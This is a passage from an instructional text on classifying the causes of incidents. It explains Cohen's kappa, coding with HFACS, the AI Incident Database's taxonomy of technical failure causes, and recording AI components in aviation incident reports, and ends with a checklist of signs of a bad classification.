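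The amount of chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each source. If both label 20 factors technical, 15 organisational and 5 each environmental, societal and political, the expected agreement by chance is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.28.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

κ = (0.70 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) = 0.42 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.58.

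A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, people often call 0.58 moderate. With 50 factors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.41 to 0.76. Ten factors, as in the 737 MAX table, are too few for a useful estimate.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on nearly all factors. Suppose two coders each label 45 of the 50 factors organisational and the other 5 technical. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the coders agree on 46 factors, or 92 per cent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. Analysts should therefore report the raw agreement and the number of factors in each category alongside kappa.

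If a factor may have several sources, the coders can answer yes or no for each source and calculate a kappa for each of the five. They should do this before discussing their answers, then look at where they disagreed. If most disagreements are between organisational and political sources, they should revise the rule that separates those two. The coders should also test whether they extract the same factors from the documents, because a high kappa on a ready-made list would hide differences in extraction.

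Coders can disagree even when they use the fixed categories of HFACS. One coder might class the Lion Air first officer's inadequate trimming as a skill error, while another might put more weight on the airline's ineffective retraining and record a failure of supervision. Both could be right, so the coders need a rule for when to use one category and when to use both.

A published kappa for HFACS applies to the version, training and accident reports that the coders used, so an airline can't assume that its own staff would reach the same kappa. Kappa also depends on how detailed the categories are. If coders assign one category per factor, combining the categories into the four broad layers can't lower their raw agreement, because two people who chose the same category also chose the same layer. It may still lower kappa, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance.

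High agreement doesn't prove that the coding is correct. Two people who relied on the early report about Amazon's drones might agree that rain was the cause and both be wrong.

### Causes inferred from news reports

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme sorts incidents by the harm they caused, and another sorts causes by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional and when it happened. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

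The database's Goals, Methods and Failures scheme deals with technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) explain it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. The coder first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news reports. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer the method, such as a particular type of neural network. Finally, the coder infers the technical cause, such as biased training data. The coder marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to passages in the reports and explains the choice.

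In the first 41 incidents, coders marked 51.32 per cent of the labels "potential". The averages that Pittaras and McGregor report imply about 304 labels, including about 156 marked "potential". About 49 labels described goals. If all of those were known, only about 39 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were known. Marking the uncertainty is good practice, but anyone who drops the marks before counting will present more than a hundred inferences as facts.

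Using earlier incidents as precedents can also spread guesses. Suppose a coder guesses that biased data caused a drone's vision failure. The next coder finds this entry, sees a similar drone and makes the same guess. After ten such cases, biased data looks like a well-established cause even if nobody has examined the datasets. Coders can limit this by using only "known" labels as precedents.

News reports are especially weak on decisions inside companies. Investigators found the 737 MAX simulator result in internal records, and reporters who wrote about the Lion Air crash the next day could not have known about it. The scheme also deliberately covers only technical causes, and Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. A count of its labels therefore can't show that organisational or political sources matter less than technical ones.

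Even the number of incidents depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If MCAS had been AI, the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta would count only under the first definition. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that it is unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. A database could reasonably record the two crashes as separate incidents or as one recurring problem.

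### Recording AI in aviation's own reports

Aviation has an advantage over most users of AI because it already reports and investigates near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI incidents. But reporting works only if people use it properly. KNKT concluded that the Denpasar flight met the definition of a serious incident that required investigation, but the log entry left out the facts that would have shown how serious it was. None of the log pages KNKT received contained the fault codes that help engineers trace a problem.

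Aviation's common occurrence categories, such as "loss of control in flight", mostly describe the event rather than its cause. Investigators would probably classify a learned component's mistake as a system or component failure, together with faults in ordinary software. They can name AI as a cause in the text of a report, as KNKT named MCAS, but a search by category alone would not find it.

An airline or regulator can add a few fields to its own forms without waiting for an international change. For the runway camera, these should record whether the suspect part was trained on data, which version was installed, what it output and whether the crew received a warning. Another field should record whether the part's role in the event is established, suspected or ruled out. Without it, a database would not distinguish a camera that was only on board from one that steered the aircraft off the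 centreline.

### Signs of a bad classification

- The list mixes failure modes with sources, or does not name the system under study.
- An entry such as "pilot error", "weather" or "poor culture" has no explanation of how it contributed.
- Every important source lies outside the organisation that did the classification.
- The evidence comes from one investigation, and nobody has asked what that investigation was set up to find.
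- Suspected causes look the same as established ones in the totals.
- A small change in how the analyst splits or labels the factors reverses the main conclusion.
- The coders discussed their answers before measuring agreement, or only one person did the coding.
- The AI label rests on a headline, and nobody has checked whether the system contained a learned component.
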